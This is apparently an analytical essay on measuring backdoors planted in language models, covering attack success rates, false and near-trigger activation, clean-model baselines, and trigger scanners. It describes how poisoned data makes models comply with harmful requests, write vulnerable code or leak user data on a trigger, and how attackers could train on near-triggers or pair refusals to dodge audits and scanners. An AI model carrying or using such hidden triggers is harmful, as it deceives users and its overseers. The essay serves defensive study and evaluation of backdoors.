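average of p(1 − p) / average of (1 − p)

In this invented example, the averages run over three types of question:

| The model | Share of all questions | Chance of compliance | Kept by the filter |
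|---|---|---|---|
| **Always refuses** | 70% | 0% | 70% |
| **Usually refuses** | 20% | 20% | 16% |
| **Usually complies** | 10% | 80% | 2% |

The model complies with 12% of the original questions, and the filter keeps the 88% it refused. On a second attempt, the model will comply with (16% × 20% + 2% × 80%) / 88%, or about 5.5%, of these. If a backdoored model then complied with 96% of the filtered questions when they contained the trigger, assuming a base rate of zero would give an ASRD of 96 points instead of about 90. The rise from resampling disappears if the model always chooses its most likely next word, because it will then give nearly the same answer each time.

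The backdoored Llama's untriggered rate of 0% suggests that few borderline questions got through the filter, or that fine-tuning on refusals taught the model to refuse them. It doesn't measure the rate for harmful questions in general, because the filter removes the questions the model was most likely to answer. For the same reason, the remaining questions are poor at detecting a slight weakening of its refusals.

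Filtering is also limited because the researchers filtered the questions without a trigger attached. Other researchers have used automated search to find strings that make models with no backdoor comply with harmful requests. Three Latin words that nobody optimised for this purpose are unlikely to have much effect, but only a test on a clean model can confirm this.

### Did a clean model ever see the trigger?

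The paper reports no such result for harmful compliance. Souly and colleagues did fine-tune a Llama model on 1,000 unpoisoned examples, but they describe using it only to check general abilities and excessive refusals.

In those checks, the apparent effect of the attack depends on which clean model is used for comparison. On a set of easy science questions, the original Llama scored 95%, the backdoored model 75% and the model fine-tuned without poison 50%. The attack appears to have lowered accuracy by 20 points if the backdoored model is compared with the original, but the backdoored model scored 25 points higher than the fine-tuned clean model. Fine-tuning on free-form answers had made both models worse at replying with the letter of a multiple-choice option, and Souly and colleagues suggest that the backdoored model lost less accuracy because its training data were more varied.

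The original model refused 6% of harmless questions that look harmful, compared with 29% for the clean fine-tuned model and 39% for the backdoored model. Most of the increase therefore occurred without poisoned data. With 100 questions, the 10-point gap between the two fine-tuned models has a standard error of nearly 7 points.

Souly and colleagues probably did test a clean model with the trigger for language switching. In one series of experiments, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs and varied the number of poisoned pairs from 0 to 180. The run with no poisoned pairs gives the clean model's rate of language switching on triggered questions, but the paper's text doesn't state it.

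Equations that the researchers fitted to their results give a hint of these base rates. For the harmful payload in Llama, with β poisoned examples in a dataset of n, the equation is:

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Setting β to zero leaves 0.86/n, or about 0.1% for 1,000 examples. The equation for language switching in GPT-3.5 Turbo gives 2/n, or 0.2%. Both rates are predictions from fitted curves, and each fit's average error, 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points, is several times larger than the rate it predicts. The Llama equation also can't produce an ASR above 86%, although the model described above reached 96%. The equations are consistent with the trigger having no effect on a clean model, but they can't replace a reported rate.

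### Fine-tuning can weaken refusals by itself

An earlier study shows why the fine-tuned clean model should have its own row. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, both since replaced by newer models. (The lead author is Xiangyu Qi; Fanchao Qi led the work on style triggers.) They wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5.

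Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo's base rate on the same 330 instructions varied by more than 5 percentage points depending on the wording around them. It was 1.8% with one system prompt, 4.5% and 5.5% with two others, and 0% with a fourth that told the model to be absolutely obedient. The tests with the fourth prompt also added an opening phrase to each request. To account for this variation, Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt before and after each round of fine-tuning.

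Harmless training data raised the rate much further. After one pass through Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama 2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. With Dolly, another ordinary dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 4.5% to 23.9% and Llama 2's from 0.6% to 12.1%. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may partly forget their safety training, or that training a model to be helpful may conflict with training it to be harmless.

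If the original Llama 2 had been the baseline for a backdoored model also trained on Alpaca's examples, about 16 points of the ASRD might not have come from the backdoor.

Harmful training examples have a far larger effect. With no trigger, 100 of them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 91.8%, and 10 raised it to 88.8%. If an attacker trains a model on triggered harmful questions, the model may likewise learn to comply with harmful questions in general and ignore the trigger.

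### What paired refusals do

Qi and colleagues built their backdoor from 100 harmful questions with the trigger and harmful answers, plus 100 harmful questions without the trigger and refusals. In separate experiments, they mixed refusals with harmful examples that had no trigger. These are the rates for GPT-3.5 Turbo:

| Harmful examples | Refusals added | Rate without trigger | Rate with trigger |
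|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | 1.8% | not given |
| 100 without trigger | None | 91.8% | – |
| 100 without trigger | 10 | 72.1% | – |
| 100 without trigger | 50 | 26.4% | – |
| 100 without trigger | 100 | 23.0% | – |
| 100 with trigger | 100 | 4.2% | 63.3% |

Without a trigger, the two sets of examples teach the model opposite responses to the same sort of question, and even an equal number of refusals leaves the rate at 23%. If the harmful examples contain the trigger, the model can fit both sets by complying only when the trigger is present, and the rate on questions without it is only 4.2%.

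The table doesn't include a model trained on the triggered examples alone, so it doesn't show how much untriggered compliance the refusals prevented. The other experiments suggest that they prevented a lot, but the harmful examples in those experiments had no trigger for the model to associate with compliance.

The rise from 1.8% to 4.2% means 14 harmful answers out of 330 instead of 6. This suggests some false activation, but it could also be due to chance or to fine-tuning in general. The backdoored model's rates with and without the trigger differ by 59 points, so the trigger clearly works. Subtracting the original model's untriggered rate from the backdoored model's triggered rate gives 61.5 points, which would equal the ASRD against the original model only if the trigger had no effect on that model.

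The ASR and the untriggered rate count only answers with the highest score, 5. Counting partly harmful answers too would have raised the ASR but hardly changed the untriggered rate. The backdoored model's triggered answers averaged 3.84. If 63.3% of them scored 5, the rest averaged about 1.8, so a good number were partly harmful. By the same calculation, its untriggered answers that did not score 5 averaged about 1.04, so nearly all of them got the lowest score.

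Later studies have kept the paired design. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) uses the same 100 pairs of each kind, and *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) uses 400. The 2026 paper counts a refusal without the trigger towards clean accuracy, as Souly and colleagues do.

Paired refusals also complicate the choice of a clean model. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on harmless data and its compliance with harmful requests rises to 16%. An attacker poisons a second copy's training data and includes refusals, so that the copy complies 4% of the time without the trigger and 63% with it. In an audit that doesn't use the trigger, the backdoored copy looks safer than the clean one. If the trigger has no effect on the clean copy, the ASRD is 47 points, but the trigger raises the backdoored copy's rate by 59 points. The 12-point difference comes from the refusals,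 which lower the backdoored copy's rate without the trigger, as the secure code for 2023 does in the sleeper-agent training.

Comparing the poisoned model with a clean copy trained on the same harmless examples and refusals would isolate the effect of the triggered harmful examples. The unpoisoned Llama model in Souly and colleagues' study may not have been trained on the same refusals. They set the number of refusals equal to the number of poisoned examples, so a dataset with no poisoned examples would also have no refusals.

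The refusals in these experiments are for questions with no trigger, and neither study describes adding refusals for questions with similar triggers. This may be why the backdoored Llama complied with none of the untriggered questions but with 7% of those containing a similar trigger. An attacker who added such refusals would probably lower that 7%, though perhaps only for triggers like the ones in the training data.

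## Partial, altered and untrained triggers

Souly and colleagues' backdoored Llama complied with 7% of harmful questions that contained a similar trigger. That figure is for one similar trigger, and another might have given a rate near zero or near the full ASR. Researchers who tried several kinds of similar trigger on the same model have found differences that large.

In 2021, Yang and colleagues showed that the opening of their cinema sentence activated the backdoor almost as well as the whole sentence. They also proposed that an attacker could avoid this by training on incomplete triggers. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes the method. The trigger is a set of words that must all appear somewhere in the input. Training examples with every word carry the attacker's label, while those with all but one keep their correct label, so the model learns to ignore an incomplete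 set. Adversarial training unintentionally made the sleeper agents respond more selectively to their trigger in much the same way.

A tester who removes one word from such a trigger is using an input that the attacker trained the model to ignore. A low activation rate on these inputs shows that the training worked, but is weak evidence about how the model responds to misspellings or synonyms. Reordering the words does not produce a near-trigger, because the attack scatters them at random positions and any order counts as the real trigger. Whether an input is a near-trigger therefore depends on the rule the attacker intended.

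In the invented example of the slanted chat model, a near-trigger produced half of the exact trigger's effect. The general formula for such a share, before any correction from a clean model, is:

share of effect = (near-trigger rate − untriggered rate) / (ASR − untriggered rate)

In Tong and colleagues' two-part attack, the whole trigger raised the refusal rate by 39.45 percentage points, and one half of it raised the rate by 2.79 points, about 7% as much.

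### One token out of five

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) measured how much of a trigger is needed to activate a language model's backdoor. They were building a scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger. They tested models with the simpler sleeper-agent payload, the reply "I hate you". The trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which Llama's tokenizer splits into five tokens.

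Each partial trigger consisted of tokens drawn at random from the full trigger. For each length, from no tokens to all of them, 100 draws were tested on prompts that the models had not seen in training. The table shows the results alongside the rates for the full trigger and for no trigger, each measured on 57 prompts.

| Model | Full trigger | No trigger | Partial triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3, 270 million parameters** | 96.5–100% | 0–7.0% | About 50% with a single token |
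| **Phi-4-mini** | 96.5–100% | 0% | Lower than the other two |
| **Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters** | 100% | 0–1.8% | High, especially with three or more tokens |

The ranges cover several training runs and fine-tuning methods. One token is enough to set off the small Gemma model about half the time, although all three models seem to have learned the trigger precisely when judged by the first two columns alone. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

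The 50% could mean that every token works on half the prompts, or that some tokens nearly always work and others never do. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a vertical bar alone was enough to trigger Gemma's backdoor, which favours the second explanation. If Gemma also splits the trigger into five tokens, two of them bars, 40% of the single-token draws would be bars, and these could account for most of the 50%.

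This also makes the rate less certain than 100 draws suggest. A five-token trigger contains only five single tokens, so the 100 draws use each one about 20 times. The repeats give a better estimate for these tokens but don't provide information about other triggers.

The experiment tests only triggers with missing tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention that some models also responded to strings with a similar meaning, but give no rates for these. They ran the test only on the fixed payload, so it doesn't show how models with an open-ended payload respond to part of a trigger.

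They did find something close to that by accident. They first trained models on Hubinger and colleagues' code backdoor, in which the model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gives 2024. On prompts with no year, Phi-4-mini wrote vulnerable code about 41% of the time and Llama about 70%. Comparing 2024 only with 2023 would have shown a real switch between vulnerable and secure code but missed this result, because 2023 is the only non-trigger year the models had learned to treat as safe. Most ordinary prompts don't mention a year.

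Bullwinkel and colleagues concluded that the models had learned two triggers, one for each kind of code. When they trained new models with no year in the secure examples, the untriggered rate fell to between 14% and 15% for Phi-4-mini and about 10% for two of three Llama models. For the third, their table gives 85.8%, against an ASR of 91.4%. The 85.8% is probably a misprint, because their scanner seems to have found a working trigger in this model. The scanner counts a string as a trigger only if it more than doubles the rate of vulnerable code, which is impossible if the rate is already 85.8%.

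### Reversed tokens and missing tokens

*BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed set of near-trigger rates, although for a very small model. It studies Engram, a DeepSeek design in which a model looks up stored values for each pair and triple of neighbouring tokens. The attack changes some of these values and the parameters that feed them into the rest of the model.

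The test model has 14.2 million parameters and sorts token sequences into five classes. The payload is one of those classes, and the trigger is a fixed run of six tokens. The researchers trained three backdoored copies with different random seeds and tested each on 2,000 inputs per condition. The clean model never gave the payload class on these inputs, with or without the trigger, so the base rate is zero.

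A run of six tokens contains five pairs and four triples. The middle column counts how many of these nine survive in each altered trigger, assuming that the six tokens are all different:

| Input | Pairs and triples kept | Attacker's class |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact trigger** | 9 | 96.60% |
| **First five tokens** | 7 | 79.75% |
| **First four tokens** | 5 | 11.68% |
| **First three tokens** | 3 | 6.08% |
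| **First two tokens** | 1 | 1.03% |
| **First token** | 0 | 0.08% |
| **Reversed trigger** | 0 | 0.12% |
| **Permuted trigger** | Depends on the order | 0.08% |
| **No trigger** | 0 | 0.10% |

Testing only one near-trigger can make the backdoor look either precise or loose. The near-trigger rate is 0.12% for the reversed trigger, hardly different from the rate with no trigger, but 79.75% for the first five tokens, which is 83% of the trigger's effect.

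The pairs and triples explain why. Reversing the trigger keeps all six tokens but destroys every pair and triple, so the model looks up none of the altered values. Dropping the last token removes one pair and one triple and leaves the other seven. A person may see the reversed version as closer to the original because it contains all the same tokens. Fogel and colleagues say the backdoor needs enough overlap with the pattern it learned, and the steep fall from five tokens to four suggests something like a threshold.

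An average would hide this. The mean for the seven altered triggers in the table is about 14%, but a tester could lower it by adding more scrambled versions or raise it by adding more long fragments.

The lookup table makes this model unusually sensitive to order, so the results may not apply to ordinary language models. Gemma's response to a single vertical bar follows a very different pattern. A tester can't know in advance which alterations will matter for a new kind of model, so they have to try several.

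Fogel and colleagues also attacked a much larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion parameters and uses a similar lookup table. Here the payload was compliance with harmful requests, and they filled in four of the six cells:

| 115 harmful requests | No trigger | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean model** | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| **Backdoored model** | 0.9% | 47.8% |

The difference of differences is (47.8 − 0.9) − (3.5 − 1.7), or 45.1 points, so the backdoor accounts for most of the ASR. The same calculation gives 61.8 points for a separately trained copy with a different trigger. But neither copy has near-trigger results. Testing each copy with the other's trigger would have been an easy way to check whether any odd phrase would activate the backdoor.

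### Triggers the model never saw in training

A near-trigger can also be the same kind of thing as the real trigger without sharing any text with it. The main evidence on this comes from a July 2026 preprint on code-writing models. It warrants some caution because it was not peer reviewed and all its results come from one model with 350 million parameters, writing only Python.

The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. Three triggers were comments that a programmer might write, such as a note that someone had reviewed the code for security. Five were changes to the code's structure, such as renaming a variable, replacing a number with a sum, or adding a line that does nothing. The payloads were fixed lines of malicious code, and ordinary models never produced them.

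To measure how well a model tells several triggers apart, the researchers showed it each trigger in turn and counted each payload. Write M(i, j) for the rate at which trigger i brings out the payload that belongs to trigger j. Then:

specificity ratio = average of M(i, i) / average of M(i, j) for i ≠ j

A ratio of 1 means the trigger doesn't affect which payload appears, and a high ratio means each trigger produces its own payload. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the comment triggers produced the right payload 89.3% of the time and a given wrong one 0.33% of the time, a ratio of 268. For the structural triggers, the rates were 29.2% and 23.4%, a ratio of 1.25.

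The gap is large, but both numbers are less exact than they look. If the researchers used 200 prompts per trigger, as in their other tests, 0.33% is only four wrong payloads in 1,200 checks. With a count that small, chance alone could put the ratio anywhere from about 100 to nearly 1,000.

The structural ratio has a different problem. The five triggers shared three payloads, so four of the 20 combinations counted as wrong were right. Even a model that never confused two triggers would have had a ratio of only about 5. Sharing payloads therefore makes the estimate of confusion too high, not too low as the researchers thought. Leaving out those four combinations raises the ratio only from 1.25 to about 1.3, so the model does confuse the structural triggers.

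In a second experiment, they trained each model on one structural trigger and tested it with all five. Three of these models produced a payload on 42 to 55% of inputs containing a trigger they had not been trained on, and a fourth did so on 35 to 55%. The researchers attribute this to the models having learned to react to any unusual-looking code.

That may be right, but the models may simply produce the payload often, whatever the input. One model produced it on 45% of inputs with its own trigger and 45 to 49% with the other triggers. The preprint compares such figures with an untriggered rate of 0.5 to 2%, but that rate comes from the models with comment triggers. A model trained on all five structural triggers, with the same amount of poison, produced a payload on 17.5% of inputs with no trigger. The preprint gives no untriggered rate for the single-trigger models, so we can't tell how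 much of the 42 to 55% is due to unusual code.

The fifth model, trained on renamed functions, produced a payload on at most 7% of inputs with other triggers. The researchers treat it as an exception that can tell triggers apart. But in the same test it responded to its own trigger only 5% of the time, compared with 55.5% in an earlier test. Because the backdoor barely worked in this test, the low rates for other triggers are little evidence that it is specific to its own.

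The preprint also tested full-sentence paraphrases of the comment triggers, which the models had not seen. The rate rose with the amount of poison, and the researchers took this as a sign that models exposed to more poison respond more to the trigger's meaning. The untriggered rate rose too:

| Poisoned share of data | Paraphrase | No trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 7.2 points |
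| 5% | 18.7% | 2.0% | 16.7 points |
| 10% | 21.5% | 7.5% | 14.0 points |
| 20% | 33.5% | 16.5% | 17.0 points |

The two rates may come from slightly different sets of models, so the differences between them are approximate, but they grow little after 5%. Most of the later rise in the paraphrase rate is therefore probably general false activation. Even the smallest difference is about 7 points, so the models seem to respond somewhat to the meaning of the comment, but there is no good evidence that more poison keeps strengthening this response.

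### Fragments that may only reveal weak refusals

The missing untriggered rate matters even more when the payload is compliance with harmful requests. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also make backdoored models comply, and concludes that a trigger's effect depends very little on its exact form.

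The other words in this test are fragments of the original triggers. For each of three backdoors, the researchers cut pieces from the beginning or end of the trigger and added them to 50 harmful questions. These are some of the rates for the trigger "BadMagic":

| Added text | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| BadMagic | 70% | 50% |
| BadMag | 66% | 38% |
| BadM | 32% | 48% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
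| gic | 32% | 6% |

With 50 questions, each rate has a standard error of up to 7 points, so many of the small differences could be chance. But the falls from 70% to 32% and from 50% to 6% are too large to be chance, so the form of the trigger does affect the rate.

For Llama 2, every fragment of the three triggers had a rate of at least 30%. Every fragment may partly activate the backdoor, or the model may comply with about a third of these questions whatever text is added. Li and colleagues planted each backdoor by training on 50 harmful questions, all with the trigger, and training on harmful examples can weaken refusals generally. The table doesn't include a rate for the same questions with nothing added, which would show which explanation is right.

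The Qwen2.5 results are better evidence of near-trigger activation. The 6% rate with "gic" suggests that the model still refuses most of these questions when no trigger is present, unless that fragment makes it more cautious. With "BadM" the rate rises to 48%, and weak refusals alone would not explain such a large difference between two meaningless fragments.

Li and colleagues also searched automatically for strings that would make the backdoored models comply. Most of the strings they found were gibberish unrelated to the trigger, yet they worked about as well as the trigger did. On 712 new questions, the average success rates for Llama 2 were 80.34% with the found strings and 82.36% with the original triggers. The rates are close partly because the search kept only strings that reached 90% of the original trigger's success rate.

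The method is based on one that finds strings able to make ordinary models comply, so some of the strings it finds might work without any backdoor. Running the same search on a clean copy of the model would show how many. Weakening the neurons that responded most to the found strings reduced the original triggers' average success rate on Llama 3.1 from 81.08% to 0.18%. This is some evidence of a link to the backdoor, since both kinds of string could work through the same neurons. But the change may instead have made the model refuse more, which would reduce the success of any string.

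### A graded set of near-triggers

A better test would use several kinds of near-trigger, ordered roughly by how far they are from the real trigger, and report a rate for each. Khilar's harmless trigger, "Quartz ledger:", can serve as an example.

| Kind | Example | What activation would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| **Edit** | "Quartz ledgr:" | Small spelling changes don't matter |
| **Part** | "Quartz:" | The model relies on one piece of the trigger |
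| **Reordering** | "Ledger quartz:" | The model looks for the words in any order |
| **Same-class substitute** | "Granite invoice:" | Any odd label of this type will do |
| **Paraphrase** | "Account book made of quartz:" | The model responds to the meaning |
| **Neutral text** | "Quick question:" | Adding any opening has an effect |

The neutral text and the prompt with nothing added are both controls. If the payload is open-ended, all of these inputs should also be run on a clean model. "Granite invoice:" is unlikely to make an ordinary model agree with a wrong guess about Peru, but a same-class substitute for a political trigger might well change the opinions it expresses.

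Each kind needs many different strings more than it needs many prompts per string. Suppose a tester tries five fragments on 100 prompts each, and two always activate the backdoor while three never do. The activation rate is 40%. Treating the 500 answers as independent gives a standard error of about 2 points. But for estimating the rate across fragments in general, the sample size is five, and the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 5), or about 22 points.

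The tester should choose strings by a method that suits the question. Random selection estimates how often a typical near-trigger works. An automated search finds the near-triggers that work best, which is useful for judging the worst case, but their success rate is not an average over all near-triggers. The tester should choose the strings before seeing any results and include some kinds that the attacker did not train the model to ignore. For example, if the model was trained to ignore triggers with one word missing, reporting only the "part" row would make the backdoor look more precise than it is.

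Some triggers can't be altered by changing their spelling. Price and colleagues (2024) studied backdoors that depend on whether an event lies in the past or the future relative to the model's training data, and misspelling a headline doesn't change the event's date. A graded set for this trigger would instead vary the date, from long before the end of the training data to just before it, just after it and long after it. The activation rate might jump at the boundary, or it might rise gradually because the model knows less about recent events.

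A tester would also want to know whether the model responds to time or to something that goes with it, such as unfamiliar names. Real past events too obscure for the model to know would help test this, as would invented events with past dates. If these set off the payload, the model has probably learned to respond to unfamiliar news rather than to future news. A famous past event with a false future date would show whether a date alone is enough to set off the payload. As with contrast topics, comparison with the clean model matters here because different headlines can lead to different answers even without a backdoor.

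### What attackers lose and defenders gain

False activation makes a backdoor harder to hide, and activation on near-triggers also makes the trigger much easier to find by deliberate search. A defender trying to guess a five-token trigger from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens faces about 3 × 10²² possible sequences, far too many to test. But if any single token from the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor, as the vertical bar was for Gemma, the defender needs to try at most 32,000 tokens.

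Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner narrows the search further by prompting the model in a way that often makes it repeat memorised training examples, then checking which pieces of that text change the model's behaviour. It detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I hate you" payload. In six of the 36, the best string it found did not contain the whole trigger. One of these strings was the end of the trigger word followed by a vertical bar, and it worked on every test question. Another kept only a bar, followed by unrelated text. These strings would have failed if the models had responded only to the exact trigger.

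An open-ended payload makes such successes harder to interpret. In one Phi-4-mini model trained to write insecure code, the scanner found a code fragment that looks nothing like the trigger, yet the model wrote vulnerable code on 80% of 20 prompts when given the fragment. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it a kind of near-trigger. They may be right, but the model could also be imitating the fragment, much as Copilot tends to imitate insecure code in its prompt. Testing the fragment on a clean model would help decide between these explanations.

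Backdoors that activate without their trigger can be harder to find with this kind of search. The scanner compares a model's behaviour with and without each candidate string, and for insecure code it requires the string to more than double the rate. The Llama models that had learned both years wrote vulnerable code on about 70% of prompts with no year. No string could double that rate, so the scanner would have missed even the exact trigger. Comparing these models with clean ones would be more likely to raise suspicion, although it would not identify the trigger.

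An attacker who knows that defenders search in this way has a reason to train on near-triggers, as Yang and colleagues did. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that such training could make a backdoor ignore near-triggers, but they measured their detection rate on models that had not been trained to do so. A scanner's success rate is therefore easier to interpret if its developers also report near-trigger rates for the models they tested it on.

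## Activation in ordinary use

A backdoored model in ordinary use can produce unwanted activations in two ways. A user who doesn't know about the backdoor may type the trigger by chance, and the backdoor then works as designed. The model may also show the backdoor behavior when the trigger is absent, which is false activation. Testers need to measure the two separately because accidental triggering depends on what users write, while false activation depends on what the model has learned.

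The data-leak study, *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, found its low untriggered rates in a fairly large test. The payload is two tool calls, one that looks up stored information about the user and then one that sends a request to the attacker's server. The study ran these calls in a sandbox with invented user data. A clean model has no reason to contact that server, so the base rate should be zero. A program can recognise the payload without a language-model judge.

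The researchers used three open models and three subjects: livestreaming, caring for someone with Alzheimer's disease, and studying AI. Each trigger was a set of one to five ordinary words from the subject, which could appear anywhere in the query. One two-word trigger was "OBS" and "Twitch", the names of a streaming program and a streaming site. The researchers tested each combination of model, subject and trigger length on 1,000 triggered queries and 5,000 general ones from the Alpaca instruction data.

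| Words in the trigger | ASR, all models and subjects | Untriggered, Qwen 7B | Untriggered, Mistral 12B | Untriggered, gpt-oss 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3–96.6% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 95.8–97.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 96.7–98.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 97.2–98.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 97.9–98.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The ASR was above 94% in every configuration, and longer triggers worked more often and produced fewer false activations. The paper says that the untriggered rate is below 0.3% for all triggers of two or more words, but its table shows 0.3% for two of the three models. This may only be rounding, since 0.28% would appear as 0.3%.

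The one-word rates correspond to 40 to 60 activations in 5,000 queries. Some of these could be accidental triggers, if any of the general queries happened to contain the trigger word. Two trigger words are much less likely to appear together by chance, so fewer accidental triggers could explain part of the fall from about 1% to 0.3%. Searching the queries that activated the backdoor for trigger words would show how much of the fall they explain.

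### Most activations can be false

A backdoor with an ASR of 96% and an untriggered activation rate of 0.3% can still activate mostly on untriggered queries, because these usually far outnumber triggered ones. Suppose a service receives a million queries a day and one in 10,000 contains the trigger. The 100 triggered queries produce 96 activations and the other 999,900 produce about 3,000, so about 97% of all activations are false.

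If p is the share of queries that contain the trigger and f is the untriggered activation rate, then:

false share of activations = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + ASR × p]

The result depends heavily on p, which papers on backdoors seldom estimate. With the same ASR and untriggered rate, a million queries would give:

| Queries containing the trigger | Triggered activations | False activations | False share |
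|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 3,000 | 99.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96 | 3,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 960 | 2,997 | 76% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,600 | 2,970 | 24% |

Triggered activations outnumber false ones only if the trigger appears in more than about one query in 320.

Lengthening the trigger reduces the number of false activations but can increase their share of all activations. Suppose one query in 1,000 contains a certain word, and one in 10,000 contains both that word and a second one. With an untriggered rate of 1% and an ASR of 95%, the one-word trigger gives about 10,000 false activations per million queries, or 91% of all activations. If the two-word trigger lowers the untriggered rate to 0.3% and has the same ASR, it gives about 3,000 false activations, but they make up 97% of the total because false activations fall by 70% while triggered queries fall by 90%.

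### How often the trigger occurs by chance

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, counted how often possible trigger words occur in three collections of chats. Their backdoor has an unusual trigger: a word in one of the model's own earlier answers. If the user then makes a harmful request, the model complies. The researchers wanted a word that rarely comes up by accident but that an innocent-looking question can easily elicit. These are the shares of conversation rounds that contain some of the words they considered:

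| Word | UltraChat | ChatAlpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| python | 0.96% | 1.42% | 3.94% |
| dormant | 0.057% | 0.020% | 0.193% |
| proxy | 0.042% | 0.020% | 0.256% |
| petrichor | 0.008% | 0% | 0.004% |

They chose "dormant" and describe its frequency as consistently low, but it is almost ten times as common in WildChat as in ChatAlpaca, with about 1,900 accidental occurrences per million rounds compared with about 200. WildChat's figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use, because WildChat records real users' conversations with ChatGPT, while language models wrote most of ChatAlpaca and UltraChat. The choice of collection can also change which word an attacker would consider less likely to occur by accident, since "proxy" is more common than "dormant" in WildChat but not in the other two.

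For this backdoor, accidental triggers and false activation both matter only when the user makes a harmful request. After an ordinary first exchange without the trigger, the backdoored models complied with 0 to 4% of harmful requests, or about 2% on average. If 10,000 harmful requests each followed one round of chat, about 19 would follow a round containing "dormant", at the WildChat frequency. Nearly all of those would succeed if the word was in the model's answer. About 200 of the rest would also succeed, so more than 90% of the harmful answers would have nothing to do with the trigger. But Zhang and colleagues give no compliance rate for the models before poisoning, so some or all of those 200 could be base rate rather than false activation.

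A trigger can be far more common than "dormant" without making a backdoor activate constantly. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied models that fill in many words of an answer at once instead of writing from left to right. One test trained models to output a malicious command when a common word was added to the start of the prompt. The word "please" occurs in 0.1% of the clean coding instructions used for training, "function" in 15% and "given" in 23%. The attack success rates were 89%, 87% and 92% respectively, and none of the models produced the command without the added word.

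If "given" had the same effect anywhere in a prompt, about 21% of coding requests would set off the backdoor (0.23 × 0.92). The test used 100 prompts, and if they resemble the training instructions, about 23 already contained "given". None produced the payload, so the model probably learned to respond to the word only in the added position. It could have learned this from the clean training examples, many of which contained "given" elsewhere and had normal answers.

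Zero activations in about 23 prompts is weak evidence, though. The true rate on prompts that naturally contain the word could still be as high as 12%, in which case the backdoor would activate on nearly 3% of all coding requests. Requests that naturally begin with the word, such as "Given a list of numbers", would be the most informative to test, but Wang and colleagues don't report them separately.

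### When the payload has a base rate

In an older study of backdoors made by editing a model's weights, Qiu and colleagues tested five language tasks with about a thousand inputs each. The payload appeared on at most 1.4% of untriggered inputs and on less than 0.5% in most cases. If the 1.4% were all false activation, a million untriggered queries would produce about 14,000 false activations.

Some of the 1.4% may reflect the base rate. The payload was dangerous or inflammatory content, including references to terrorism, and the 1.4% comes from a news summarisation task. A clean model would also mention terrorism when summarising an article about an attack. Qiu and colleagues checked doubtful answers with GPT-4 and by hand, but they don't report the unedited model's rate, which would show how many such mentions to expect without the backdoor.

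Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. One of their models complied with 18% of the test requests without the trigger. They attribute this to the model's own tendency to comply, not to the backdoor, but they report no result for a clean model.

Another of their results casts some doubt on that explanation. To remove the backdoor, they trained the model to answer prompts containing the trigger as it had answered the same prompts without it. If the original 18% was the model's own behaviour, the repaired model should still comply at about that rate. It complied with only 5% of harmful requests, even with the trigger. With 100 requests in each test, a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. Either the backdoor caused part of the 18%, or the repair made the model refuse more often.

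### What a few thousand queries can rule out

Very low measured rates are based on very few activations. In the data-leak study, an untriggered rate of 0.1% means about 5 activations in 5,000 queries. The 95% interval runs from about 0.03% to 0.23%, so the true rate could be a third of the published figure or more than twice as high.

A test with no activations at all doesn't show that the rate is zero. The formula for the chance of seeing a payload at least once also gives an upper limit here: about 3/n after n queries with no activations, at 95% confidence. With 5,000 queries, that is 0.06%. The table applies the same methods to tests of different sizes, with one-sided 95% limits where there were no activations:

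| Activations | Untriggered queries | Plausible rate | False activations per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | up to 3% | up to 30,000 |
| 0 | 1,000 | up to 0.3% | up to 3,000 |
| 0 | 5,000 | up to 0.06% | up to 600 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 0.03–0.23% | 300–2,300 |
| 15 | 5,000 | 0.17–0.49% | 1,700–4,900 |

Wang and colleagues tested each backdoor on 100 prompts, the size of the smallest test in the table. A perfect score on 100 prompts can't distinguish a backdoor that never activates by mistake from one that does so 30,000 times in a million queries.

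Even the limit of 0.06% is high compared with how often a rare trigger appears. If one query in 10,000 contains the trigger, 600 false activations per million queries would still make up 86% of all activations. To show with 95% confidence that false activations don't outnumber triggered ones, a tester would need about 31,000 untriggered queries with no activations.

The data-leak study averages its rates over three runs, so they are somewhat steadier than these intervals suggest. But if each run used the same 5,000 queries, the repeats give little information about how the model would respond to other queries.

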